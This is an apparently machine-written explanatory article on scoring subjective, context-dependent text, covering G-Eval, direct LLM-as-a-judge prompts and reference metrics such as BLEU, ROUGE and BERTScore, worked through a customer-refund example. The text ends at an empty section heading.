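# G-Eval and direct LLM-as-a-judge prompting for evaluating subjective and context-dependent text

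## Scoring outputs that have no single right answer

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a given text. People use LLMs to answer customers, summarise documents and give advice, and anyone who runs one needs to know how good its answers are. A line of code can check the answer to a sum because only one answer is right. But a summary or a letter can be written in many acceptable ways, some better than others, so a person or a program has to judge its quality.

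LLM-as-a-judge means using a language model to score outputs that have no single right answer. The simplest method is a direct judge prompt, which asks the model for a score or a preference and takes its stated answer as the result. G-Eval is more structured. It adds written criteria, evaluation steps that the model drafts itself, and a final score that averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) first described the procedure on 29 March 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* followed on 9 June. It gave the wider practice its name and compared the judgments of models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 with those of people.

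### A refund that arrives on Friday

Suppose a company uses a model to answer its customers, and a customer who has already written twice asks when a refund will arrive. According to the company's record, it will arrive on Friday. The reply has to be correct and suit an annoyed reader, but an evaluator can use the record to check only whether it is correct.

Whether the reply suits its reader is a subjective judgment, meaning that competent people disagree about it and neither side can prove the other wrong. One experienced support manager would open with an apology. Another would open with the date, believing that someone writing for the third time will see an apology as more delay.

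In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) had dialogue researchers rate chatbot replies on five specific qualities and then on overall quality. They fitted a regression for each of five raters to estimate how much each specific quality counted towards that person's overall score. The weights differed, with one rater emphasising naturalness and another paying more attention to whether the reply drew on a fact supplied with the conversation. But the raters generally expected a good reply to sound natural, fit the conversation and be interesting.

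A judgment is context-dependent when the same text is good in one situation and bad in another, even if every judge agrees about both. If "Your refund arrives in five days" is true on Sunday, it is false on Monday. A breezy "Thanks for reaching out!" is harmless in reply to a first message but irritating in reply to a third. The judge therefore needs the date, the record and the earlier messages as well as the reply. The qualities worth scoring can also change. Mehri and Eskenazi point out that what people want from a dialogue system depends on the task, and they conclude that no single metric will suit every task.

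### Kinds of metric

In this field, a metric is any automatic procedure that turns an output into a number. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning* (2023) describes a metric as taking an input *x*, an output *y* and sometimes a reference *r*, which is an exemplary answer, usually written by a person. The metric returns a score *s*, or a list of scores if it measures several qualities. In the refund case, *x* is the customer's messages together with the record, *y* is the reply, and *r* would be a good support agent's reply to the same customer.

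A reference-based metric scores *y* by comparing it with *r*. BLEU and ROUGE, the best-known examples, count the words and phrases that the two texts share. A reference-free metric uses only the output and, usually, its context. This matters because references cost money, and a company that receives thousands of messages a week will not have one for each.

Reference-free metrics existed before LLM judges. USR, which Mehri and Eskenazi built in 2020, used RoBERTa, a language model far smaller than today's, and had a separate sub-metric for each of several qualities of a reply. An LLM judge replaces these sub-metrics with a large general model and an instruction in ordinary language, so a user can score a new quality by writing a new instruction. Mistral AI's documentation page *Judges* recommends this approach for criteria that are hard to capture in code, such as helpfulness and the two qualities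 the refund reply needs, factual accuracy and tone.

Most LLM judges work without a reference, but they can use one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* includes a variant that places a reference solution in the prompt, which helped the judge grade mathematics. The term "reference-free" therefore refers to a metric's inputs rather than to the use of an LLM as the scorer.

### Two meanings of "LLM-as-a-judge"

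G-Eval asks a language model to score a text, so it is a kind of LLM-as-a-judge. Comet's *G-Eval* and DeepEval's *G-Eval* both classify it that way. Other evaluation tools use "LLM-as-a-judge" only for the simpler method of direct prompting and list G-Eval beside it as an alternative.

Kiln, a toolkit for building and testing AI systems, offers G-Eval and "LLM as Judge" as separate options, although its user guide, *Evaluate the quality of your models/tasks using state of the art evals*, calls G-Eval "an enhanced form of LLM as Judge". Kiln's code defines "LLM as Judge", also called "direct evaluation", as asking the model for a score and using what it returns. But the code gives both options the same evaluation steps and the same instruction to reason before scoring, and they differ only in how the score is calculated. If the model assigns a 51% probability to "pass" and 49% to "fail", G-Eval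 returns 0.51 and LLM as Judge returns a pass.

Comparing Kiln's two options tests only the averaged score, while comparing G-Eval with a one-line request for a number also tests the criteria and the steps. A report that G-Eval did better than "LLM-as-a-judge" could describe either experiment, and readers need to see the prompts to know which. The contrast between G-Eval and a direct judge prompt is clearer.

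### How a metric is itself tested

Subjective qualities have no correct answers to check a metric against, so researchers compare the metric's scores with human ratings of the same outputs. They usually measure how closely the two correspond with a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect correspondence).

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, depends only on the order of the scores. The table shows made-up scores for five possible replies to the refund question. Each reply has an average rating from two people and a score from a metric, both on a scale of 1 to 5. The last column is the squared difference between the reply's two ranks.

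| Reply | People | Metric | Rank by people | Rank by metric | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Your refund arrives on Friday. I'm sorry you have had to write three times." | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B. "I'm so sorry for the wait. The refund is due in five days." | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C. "The refund arrives on Friday." | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D. "Refunds take several days. Please be patient." | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
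| E. "Great news! Your money arrives tomorrow!" | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

With *n* items and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)). The squared differences add up to 4 and *n* is 5, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Kendall's correlation, τ, also uses order alone. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Of the ten pairs here, eight agree and two do not, so τ is 0.6. Pearson's correlation, *r*, uses the scores themselves and measures how closely they fit a straight line when plotted against each other. For these five replies it is about 0.82. The three coefficients give different numbers for the same data, so a τ from one study cannot be compared directly with a ρ from another.

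A correlation of 0.8 would be a strong result in this field, even though the metric misjudges reply E. That reply promises the money on Monday, four days too early, yet the metric gives it 3.5 out of 5 and ranks it above a reply that is merely unhelpful. This error barely affects the rank correlation (ρ) because E moves by only one place. ρ also wouldn't change if the metric added half a point to every score, but a company that blocks all replies below 3.5 would then send out reply D as well.

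The correlation also depends on whether researchers compare scores for individual outputs or average scores for each system. Mehri and Eskenazi report both for USR on one of their datasets. Its Spearman correlation with the human ratings was 0.42 across replies and 1.0 across systems. Averaging cancels much of the error in individual scores, and there were only a handful of systems to rank. A metric of this quality could help the refund company choose between two versions of its chatbot, but it would be unreliable for catching a single bad reply.

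### Three sets of human ratings

The early results for G-Eval are based on three collections of human ratings, two of news summaries and one of dialogue replies. None contains a message to a customer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in general terms, noting that they tested two tasks and expect requests in free-form language to need criteria that adapt more closely to what the user wants.

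*SummEval* is the largest of the three. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, took 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news stories, and gathered the summaries that 16 systems had produced for each. Three experts and five paid crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria, for a total of 12,800 sets of ratings:

- **Coherence:** the sentences build on one another into an organised whole.
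- **Consistency:** the summary contains only statements that the article supports.
- **Fluency:** each sentence, taken singly, is grammatical and readable.
- **Relevance:** the summary keeps the important content and leaves out the rest.

One summary in the collection shows why the criteria are separate. It describes a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover, and one of its sentences ends with the word "camera" three times in a row. Experts gave it an average of 5.0 for consistency, because its facts were right, and 1.7 for fluency. Crowd workers gave it 3.2 for consistency and 2.8 for fluency. They apparently noticed that something was wrong and mistakenly lowered the consistency score as well.

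In a second round, the experts re-examined scores that differed widely. They still disagreed most about relevance and coherence, which Fabbri and colleagues attributed to the subjectivity of the two qualities. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, dropped two of the four criteria because annotators in earlier trials had struggled to tell them apart and had rarely agreed. A modest correlation between a metric and coherence ratings may therefore reflect a weak metric or noisy ratings.

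*Topical-Chat* is a collection of some 11,000 conversations between people drawing on given facts. In work on G-Eval, the name refers to the ratings that Mehri and Eskenazi added. They picked 60 points in these conversations and assembled six possible next replies for each, 360 in all. Of the six, four came from one model under different settings, one was the original speaker's reply, and one was newly written by a person. Three raters judged whether each reply was understandable, natural, interesting and a valid continuation of the conversation, whether it used the given fact, and how good it was overall. Liu and colleagues use four of these qualities, under the names naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness. "Coherence" here means that a reply fits the preceding conversation, whereas in SummEval it means that the sentences of a summary fit together.

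Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) introduced the metric *QAGS* in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, and the name also refers to the human ratings they collected to test it. The metric generates questions from a summary, answers them once from the summary and once from the article, and checks whether the answers match. The ratings cover only factual consistency, for 235 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles and 239 from XSum, a collection of news stories with one-sentence summaries. Three people judged whether the article supported each sentence of a summary, and the majority decided. The summary's score is the share of its sentences judged to be supported, so a summary with two supported sentences out of three scores 0.67.

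The XSum half is the harder test. Its summaries reword their articles much more freely than the CNN/DailyMail summaries do, and every metric Wang and colleagues tried, including their own, correlated less well with the human ratings on XSum.

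## When comparison with a reference answer fails

ROUGE is the usual metric for summaries. Liu and colleagues report that one version, ROUGE-L, has a Spearman correlation of −0.01 with human ratings of the XSum summaries, which is about what random numbers would achieve. The formulas for ROUGE and the older metric BLEU are short enough to work through by hand, which makes it easy to see when shared wording stops being a sign of quality.

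### How BLEU and ROUGE count

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, so "the refund will" is a 3-gram. BLEU, which IBM researchers developed to evaluate machine translation, starts from the share of an output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. In *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues explain that BLEU is based on the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one.

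The n-gram precision, *p*ₙ, is the number of matching n-grams divided by the number of n-grams in the output. An n-gram counts as a match only as many times as it occurs in the reference, a limit known as clipping. For example, if the reference contains "refund" once, the output "refund refund refund" has a 1-gram precision of 1/3, whereas it would have a precision of 1 without clipping.

BLEU usually combines the precisions for *n* = 1 to 4 in a geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product. If any of the four is zero, the score is zero.

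Precision alone would favour outputs that stop early, so BLEU also has a brevity penalty, BP. Let *c* be the length of the output in words and *r* the length of the reference. BP is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and exp(1 − *r*/*c*) if it is shorter. Then:

BLEU-4 = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

When the reference is "the refund will arrive in five days", the fragment "the refund will arrive" has perfect precision for word sequences of every length from one to four. BLEU's brevity penalty, exp(1 − 7/4), lowers its score to 0.47 because the fragment has four words and the reference has seven.

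Papineni and colleagues add up the counts over a whole test set before dividing. People later began scoring one sentence at a time, which usually requires smoothing, a small constant added so that a sentence with no matching 4-grams doesn't score zero.

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 for summaries. ROUGE-N originally measured recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the output reproduces. Many users now report F1, which combines recall *R* with precision *P*:

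F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come in between. Its recall is the length of that series divided by the length of the reference, and its precision is that length divided by the length of the output.

### Scoring the refund replies

It is Sunday, the money is due on Friday, and a support agent has written the reference "the refund will arrive in five days". The chatbot replies, "the refund will not arrive in five days". These are the counts:

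| Unit | Matches | Total in reply | Total in reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-grams | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 2-grams | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 3-grams | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4-grams | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Longest common subsequence | 7 | 8 | 7 |

For ROUGE-1, precision is 7/8 and recall is 7/7, so F1 is 0.93. For ROUGE-2, precision is 5/7 and recall is 5/6, so F1 is 0.77. BLEU-4 applies no brevity penalty because the reply is longer than the reference, so the score is the fourth root of 7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5, which is 0.50.

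Two true replies do worse. One shares no words with the reference, and the other repeats it in full between two polite sentences.

| Reply | True? | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the refund will not arrive in five days" | No | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| "thank you for your patience. the refund will arrive in five days. please let us know if you need anything else" | Yes | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
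| "expect your money back by friday" | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four metrics rank the replies in the same order, with the false one first. Several separate faults cause this, and fixing one may not help with the others.

### Why the false reply comes first

Good answers to the same message can have few words in common, which is why "Expect your money back by friday" scores zero. In conversation, good answers can even differ in meaning, whereas a translation has to keep the meaning of its source sentence. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply declines and proposes something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but the model's has a BLEU score of 0.

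The false reply scores well because word counts give "not" the same weight as any other word. An edit that reverses the meaning therefore lowers the score only slightly, and even less in a longer text. Changing the order of the parts can also change the meaning while keeping the score high. For example, "A because B" and "B because A" share most of their n-grams when A and B are long phrases.

The third fault is that neither formula takes account of context such as the customer's messages, the record or the date, so a change in the situation cannot change a reply's score until someone writes a new reference. If Sunday's reference is "the refund will arrive in five days", the same reply is false on Monday but still scores 1.0. The correct reply, "the refund will arrive in four days", scores 0.86 on ROUGE-1 and 0.64 on BLEU-4. The score also cannot reflect that the customer is writing for the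 third time, and an apology counts only as extra words that the reference lacks.

### Comparing meanings with BERTScore

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares a text with a reference without requiring exact word matches. It feeds both texts to BERT or a similar language model, which converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding sentence, so the same word gets different vectors in different sentences. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum.

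Each token in the reference is paired with the most similar token in the output, and the average of these similarities is the recall. Pairing each output token with its nearest reference token gives the precision. With *x* for the reference, *y* for the output and sim for cosine similarity:

*R* = (1/|*x*|) × Σ over tokens *i* in *x* of max over *j* in *y* of sim(*i*, *j*)

*P* = (1/|*y*|) × Σ over tokens *j* in *y* of max over *i* in *x* of sim(*i*, *j*)

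F1 combines the two as before. An optional weighting makes rare words count for more than common ones.

Comparing contextual vectors helps greatly with paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues show that, when the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". Contextual vectors can place "foreign" and "imported" close together. "Expect your money back by friday" should therefore score well above zero, although a model given only the two sentences cannot determine that Friday is five days away.

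Small edits that change the meaning remain a problem for BERTScore. If the seven shared words in the false refund reply kept a similarity of 1 and "not" matched nothing, BERTScore's F1 would be 0.93, the same as ROUGE-1. In practice, "not" also shifts the vectors of the words around it, which can lower the score, but the score is still an average over all the tokens.

Zhang and colleagues tested this weakness on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs made by swapping words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". A good metric should score true paraphrases above these near-copies. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase. Guessing gives 0.5, BLEU reached 0.53 and ROUGE-L reached 0.54. The best version of BERTScore did clearly better at 0.69, but it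 still scored the non-paraphrase higher about three times in ten.

BERTScore is also lenient on legal text. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) compares metrics with human ratings of how well a simplified legal sentence preserves the original meaning, and BERTScore was higher than the human rating in 82% of cases. The scale may explain part of the gap, since Zhang and colleagues found that raw BERTScores fall in a narrow part of the possible range and proposed a rescaling. But a user who sets a pass mark without checking it against human ratings would still let bad simplifications through.

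BERTScore can't take context into account because its only inputs are the output and the reference. Liu, Lowe and colleagues give an example of this problem with older metrics that assign each word a fixed vector. Someone writes that they have never felt more sad, and the reference reply offers to listen. People gave the proposed reply, "i know, i 'm just so happy for you!!!!!!!", a poor rating, but the metrics scored it highly, probably because "happy" has a vector close to that of "welcome", a word in the reference.

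### Correlations with human ratings

Liu and colleagues tested these metrics on the three collections of ratings they used for G-Eval. The table gives Spearman correlations, averaged over the four qualities for SummEval and Topical-Chat. A dash means they did not report the metric for that collection.

| Metric | SummEval | Topical-Chat | QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | QAGS, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.19 | – | – | – |
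| ROUGE-2 | 0.21 | – | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| BLEU-4 | – | 0.26 | – | – |
| BERTScore | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

Noisy human ratings cannot account for the low SummEval figures, because G-Eval with GPT-4 averaged 0.51 on the same ratings. Overlap with a reference partly reflects a text's content but is much less informative about how well it is written. On SummEval, ROUGE-1 reaches 0.33 for relevance, which depends partly on mentioning the same content as the reference, but only 0.12 for fluency. On Topical-Chat, ROUGE-L does best on groundedness (0.33), meaning whether the reply uses the supplied fact, and worst on naturalness (0.15).

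The metrics' performance differs most between the two halves of QAGS. They are somewhat useful for checking facts in the CNN/DailyMail summaries but almost useless for the more freely worded XSum ones. One wrong name can make a one-sentence summary false while leaving most of its overlap intact, which probably helps explain why BERTScore does no better than ROUGE.

In 2016, Liu, Lowe and colleagues asked 25 volunteers to rate 100 replies to Twitter conversations and 100 replies to technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. They dropped two volunteers who agreed too little with the others. When they split the rest into two groups, the Spearman correlation between the two groups' ratings was about 0.95. On Twitter, the correlation with the volunteers' ratings was 0.34 for BLEU-4 and 0.12 for ROUGE. On Ubuntu, no metric had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings.

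Even the 0.34 correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Only four replies had a BLEU-4 score above one billionth, so the ranking came almost entirely from the smoothing constant, which let shorter matches create tiny differences in score. Function words and punctuation also raised the correlation for BLEU-2, which counts only single words and word pairs. Removing them lowered it from 0.36 to 0.20.

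Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. He counted correlations below 0.70 as low, a threshold he borrowed from medicine, where researchers must decide whether a laboratory measurement can stand in for a patient's health. Correlations were mostly 0.70 or higher only when BLEU was used to compare whole machine translation systems. They were poor for individual translations and for other kinds of text generation.

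BLEU's correlation with human judgments also varied widely between similar tasks. At the yearly WMT translation contests, its correlation with human rankings of English-to-German systems was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013 and 0.22 in 2014. A high correlation in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a metric will work in another. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a more recent review, finds that studies of many metrics often report inconsistent or no correlation with human judgments.

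### Re-tests on newer models

Language models now write far better than the systems in those studies, so the old correlations may not hold for them. *BALSAM* (2025) tested the metrics on Arabic outputs from several LLMs, with people rating 20 questions in each category. ROUGE and BLEU correlated very poorly with the ratings. BERTScore's correlation was higher but still low on average, and it varied widely between categories. Exact matching is hard in Arabic because its words take many forms. A model that gave terse answers also scored higher than models that explained their answers, much as the metrics penalised the polite refund reply. The correlations generally rose when another LLM first extracted the bare answer from each output.

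Two other studies are more favourable. *BenGER* (2026) compares the metrics with blind human grades for 45 solutions to German legal problems, 30 written by people and 15 by LLMs. BLEU had a Pearson correlation of 0.70 with the grades and ROUGE 0.68. With so few solutions, BLEU's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8, but even 0.5 would be far above the SummEval figures. The correlations are probably high because good solutions to the same legal problem must cite the same rules and use the same technical terms. The result doesn't hold equally well for all legal tasks, though. When BLEU was compared with an LLM judge's scores for thousands of solutions, the correlation was 0.42 on one collection and 0.13 on another.

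*BLEUBERI* (2025) reports that BLEU agrees surprisingly well with human preferences on general requests to a chatbot. Models trained with BLEU as the reward performed on par with models trained with a reward model, a separate network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. Human evaluators found their answers equally helpful.

This is the strongest recent evidence for BLEU, but it depends on having a high-quality reference written by a strong model for every prompt. BLEU measures how close an answer is to that reference, which can separate good answers from bad ones when their quality varies widely. Training can tolerate errors in single scores, but a company checking one particular reply cannot. The company's reference would also have to contain the right date, and a system that could write such a reference for each customer could send it as the reply.

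### The case for keeping them

BLEU was originally meant to help developers tell quickly which changes to a translation system were worth pursuing, and Reiter concludes that the evidence supports this use. References only have to be produced once, as Papineni and colleagues point out, and each evaluation then takes seconds. BERTScore is slower but still fast enough to run often. On a single graphics card, Zhang and colleagues scored 2,998 translated sentences in 15.6 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for BLEU.

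The scores are also repeatable. BLEU always gives the same score for the same texts and software settings, whereas the company behind an LLM judge may change or withdraw the model. A confident tone or a flattering opening doesn't raise the score unless the reference has the same words. Style still affects the metrics in other ways, since terse answers tend to score higher.

Early studies of translation supported comparison with references. Papineni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and English speakers' ratings of Chinese-to-English translations, but they used only five sources of translations, two of them human translators. Any reasonable metric should be able to separate people from the machines of 2002. *Correlating Automated and Human Assessments of Machine Translation Quality* (Coughlin, 2003) offers broader support. Across 124 human evaluations, BLEU closely followed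 human judgments if the systems had translated the same material or the files were large enough, even with a single reference.

More references can help with paraphrase. If a second agent adds "expect your money back by friday" as a reference, the score of the chatbot's identical reply rises from 0 to 1.0. But the false reply keeps its 0.50, because an extra reference can only add matching n-grams. Having several references also doesn't guarantee a good metric. In an image-captioning contest with about five reference captions per image, BLEU's correlation with human judgments of the 12 competing systems was still −0.02, according to figures that Zhang and colleagues cite.

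The metrics are most likely to work where the task fixes the wording. Liu, Lowe and colleagues expected BLEU to work better in dialogue systems that decide what to say before a separate component phrases it, but noted that this still needed testing. Where the wording can vary very little, simpler comparisons may work even better. *The illusion of a perfect metric* describes a study of generated code in which BLEU-4 and ROUGE-4 failed to reflect whether the code was correct. Exact match and edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, agreed best with human judgments.

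In essays and long explanations, BLEU and ROUGE often miss qualities such as argument development, factual consistency and organisation, according to *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026).

### Deciding whether to use a reference

An evaluator can test in an afternoon whether word overlap or BERTScore suits a task. The test uses about twenty typical prompts with their references. For each prompt, a second competent person writes a good answer without seeing the reference. The evaluator then makes the smallest edit that turns the reference into a bad answer, such as adding "not" or changing a date, and scores both answers against the original reference. If the bad answers often score higher than the good ones, the metric is unfit for judging single outputs on that task.

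The next step is to check whether the prompts could change in ways that call for a different answer to the same question. If a new date, a different reader or an earlier complaint would change the answer, each reference is valid only for its own situation, and the evaluator must be able to produce a new one whenever the situation changes.

A sentence that a bank must print word for word in every letter passes both checks, so exact match is enough to evaluate it. The second writer would copy it exactly and score 1.0, any damaged version would score less, and the sentence stays the same for every customer. On less rigid tasks, a metric that passes both checks may still disagree with people, so the evaluator still needs to compare its scores with human ratings.

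Comparison with a reference answer fails for the refund reply in two ways. On ROUGE-1, the independently written answer scores 0 while the damaged copy of the reference scores 0.93. The reference also goes out of date at midnight. Code can still check the date, but a judge has to assess the tone.

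## Prompting a model directly as a judge

A direct judge prompt needs one call to a language model and a few lines of code. The evaluator chooses a format, writes the instruction, adds the context and asks for a verdict in a fixed form that a program can read. A poor choice at any of these steps can change the score given to the same text.

### Choosing a format

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues describe three formats in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Pairwise comparison gives the judge a question and two answers and asks which is better, usually allowing a tie. Single-answer grading, also called pointwise scoring, gives it one answer and asks for a number. Reference-guided grading adds a reference to the prompt and works with either of the others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists these as the common formats.

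In a pairwise comparison, the judge can measure each answer against the other, which helps when the difference is small. But *n* versions of a chatbot make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows quickly, from 6 with four versions to 190 with twenty. Evaluators often run each pair in both orders to counter position bias, which doubles the number of comparisons. A sorting algorithm could skip most pairs if the verdicts were always consistent, but a judge may rank A above B, B above C and C above A. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) gives this as the reason why sorting requires the full quadratic number of comparisons.

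Pointwise scoring needs one call per answer, and users can compare the score with a pass mark. Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss subtle differences between two answers. They also expect absolute scores to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. A company that blocks every reply scoring below 6 would therefore have to reset its pass mark after switching judges.

The refund company may need both scores and pairwise comparisons. Just before sending a reply, it has no other reply to compare it with, so it needs a score. To choose between two versions of its chatbot, it can run both on the same hundred messages and compare the replies in pairs. If it has many new versions, it can compare each one only with the version in service, so that the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of new versions.

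### A direct prompt for the refund reply

A minimal pointwise prompt for the refund case could read:

> Below are a customer's message and our chatbot's reply. Rate the quality of the reply from 1 to 10. Explain your rating in one or two sentences, then write "Rating:" and the number on the last line.
>
> Message: {message}
>
> Reply: {reply}

A program fills in the fields in braces for each case. The prompt doesn't define "quality", so the model has to determine how much a wrong date counts against a kind tone and what separates a 6 from a 7. The two support managers disagree about opening with an apology, so the model also has to apply one view or the other, and the score won't show which. The prompt contains neither the date nor the company's record, so the model can assess whether "five days" is plausible but not whether it is true.

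Listing some qualities solves only part of this. The default prompt for MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of test questions, lists "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" for the judge to consider, but doesn't define or weight them. Several also don't suit a reply to an annoyed customer, since "The refund arrives on Friday" needs no depth or creativity. Anyone who copies a general prompt should first remove the qualities the task doesn't need.

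A longer prompt can make a judge more or less accurate, depending on the model. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), a long version of the prompt raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy from 94.8% to 98.0% but cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 99.6% to 82.3%. Evaluators therefore have to test a prompt on the model that will use it.

### Supplying the context

The refund prompt also needs fields for today's date, the company's record and the customer's earlier messages. The way a prompt presents a conversation can also affect the judgment. Every MT-Bench question has a follow-up, so a pairwise judge has to read two questions and four answers. Zheng and colleagues first tried splitting the two turns into separate prompts. In one case, the user asked for five ideas for turning famous artworks into activities for children, and then for a concrete plan for "your second example".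 Assistant A correctly wrote a plan for the second idea on its own list, a Dalí painting. GPT-4, the judge, looked at the second idea on Assistant B's list, the *Mona Lisa*, and marked A down for ignoring the request.

They then put both complete conversations into a single prompt and told the judge to focus on the second question. This greatly reduced the mix-ups, although they give no error rates for either design. The same mistake could easily happen with customer messages. For example, "Is it still the same day?" makes sense only next to the earlier reply that named a day.

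Current judges can misread a conversation even when they have all of it. *SimXAI* (2026) examines chats in which users ask an AI system to explain its predictions, and compares an LLM judge with human annotators on whether a question depends on earlier messages. The judge and the annotators agreed about 90% of the time in chats about text sentiment predictions, but only 77% of the time in chats about heart rate predictions. The choice of model also matters greatly. In *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark of paired multi-turn conversations, the best and worst judges are nearly 1,200 Elo points apart. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss.

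### Asking for the verdict and reading it

MT-Bench's prompts ask for a short explanation first and the verdict last. A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so the score can draw on the analysis only if it comes afterward. The explanation also lets a person check why a reply lost marks. Some evaluators leave it out to save money. The pointwise prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asks only for a whole number from 0 to 100. Beyond some point, longer reasoning seems to add little. The top judge in *RankJudge*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used about 1,700 tokens per comparison, while many mid-ranked judges used 7,000 to 10,000.

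The program that reads the verdict should search only for the fixed form. If the judge writes "This is the customer's 3rd message, and the reply ignores that. Rating: 4", a program that takes the first number records a 3 instead of a 4. When the fixed form is missing, the program should ask the judge again or mark the score as missing, because recording a zero would count the judge's mistake against the reply.

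Format errors were common with weak judges in 2023. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, often wrote sentences like "Answer A is better than answer B" instead of the required code, and between 22.5% and 78.8% of its outputs were unusable, depending on the prompt. GPT-4 made no format errors with any prompt in the same test. Software can now force a model's output to follow a set format.

### The MT-Bench study

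Zheng and colleagues tested whether such verdicts match human preferences. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories that include writing, role play, mathematics and coding. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered all the questions. They ranged from GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as a chat assistant. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better.

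Agreement here means the chance that two judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. For single-answer grading, the higher-scoring answer counts as preferred. The table shows the results for the first turn.

| Who is compared | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and a person | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 (single-answer) and a person | 60% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
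| A person and the majority of people | 81% | 90% |
| Two random judges | 33% | 50% |

In a widely quoted result, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Both figures exclude every comparison that either judge called a tie. The study also counts it as a tie when GPT-4 changed its verdict after the answers switched order. The figures therefore omit many of the hardest comparisons and count only opposite preferences as disagreement.

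GPT-4 and the human voter both had a preference in 859 of 1,343 pairwise comparisons. They preferred opposite answers in 15% of those 859, about 130 cases, or roughly one in ten overall. In almost a quarter of all cases, only one of them called a tie. GPT-4 therefore seldom preferred the answer that a person had rejected, but it often disagreed with people about whether either answer was better. For a company that wants to know how often the judge will give the same verdict as a support manager on an ordinary pair of replies, the relevant figure is 66%, the agreement rate with ties included.

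GPT-4's 85% agreement with people, against 81% between people, doesn't make it a better judge than a person. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, so human agreement is 1/3, but a judge that answers A agrees with two of the three people. A judge that always gave the majority's verdict would have reached 90% without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4 came close to the first figure and fell well short of the second. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) has the same problem. It reports that judges agreed with the human majority more than people agreed with each other, but cautions that the majority vote has already removed some of the individual raters' noise.

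Agreement also depends on which models supply the answers. Excluding ties, it rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Easy comparisons, such as GPT-4 against LLaMA-13B, therefore raise the average. Two successive versions of a company's chatbot are usually much closer in quality, so 70% is the better estimate of the agreement a judge of that generation would have reached on them.

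When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's explanation. People called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some had presumably missed an error that GPT-4 had found, but a fluent explanation can also persuade people when it is wrong, and the study did not distinguish between these cases.

### Where a reference helps

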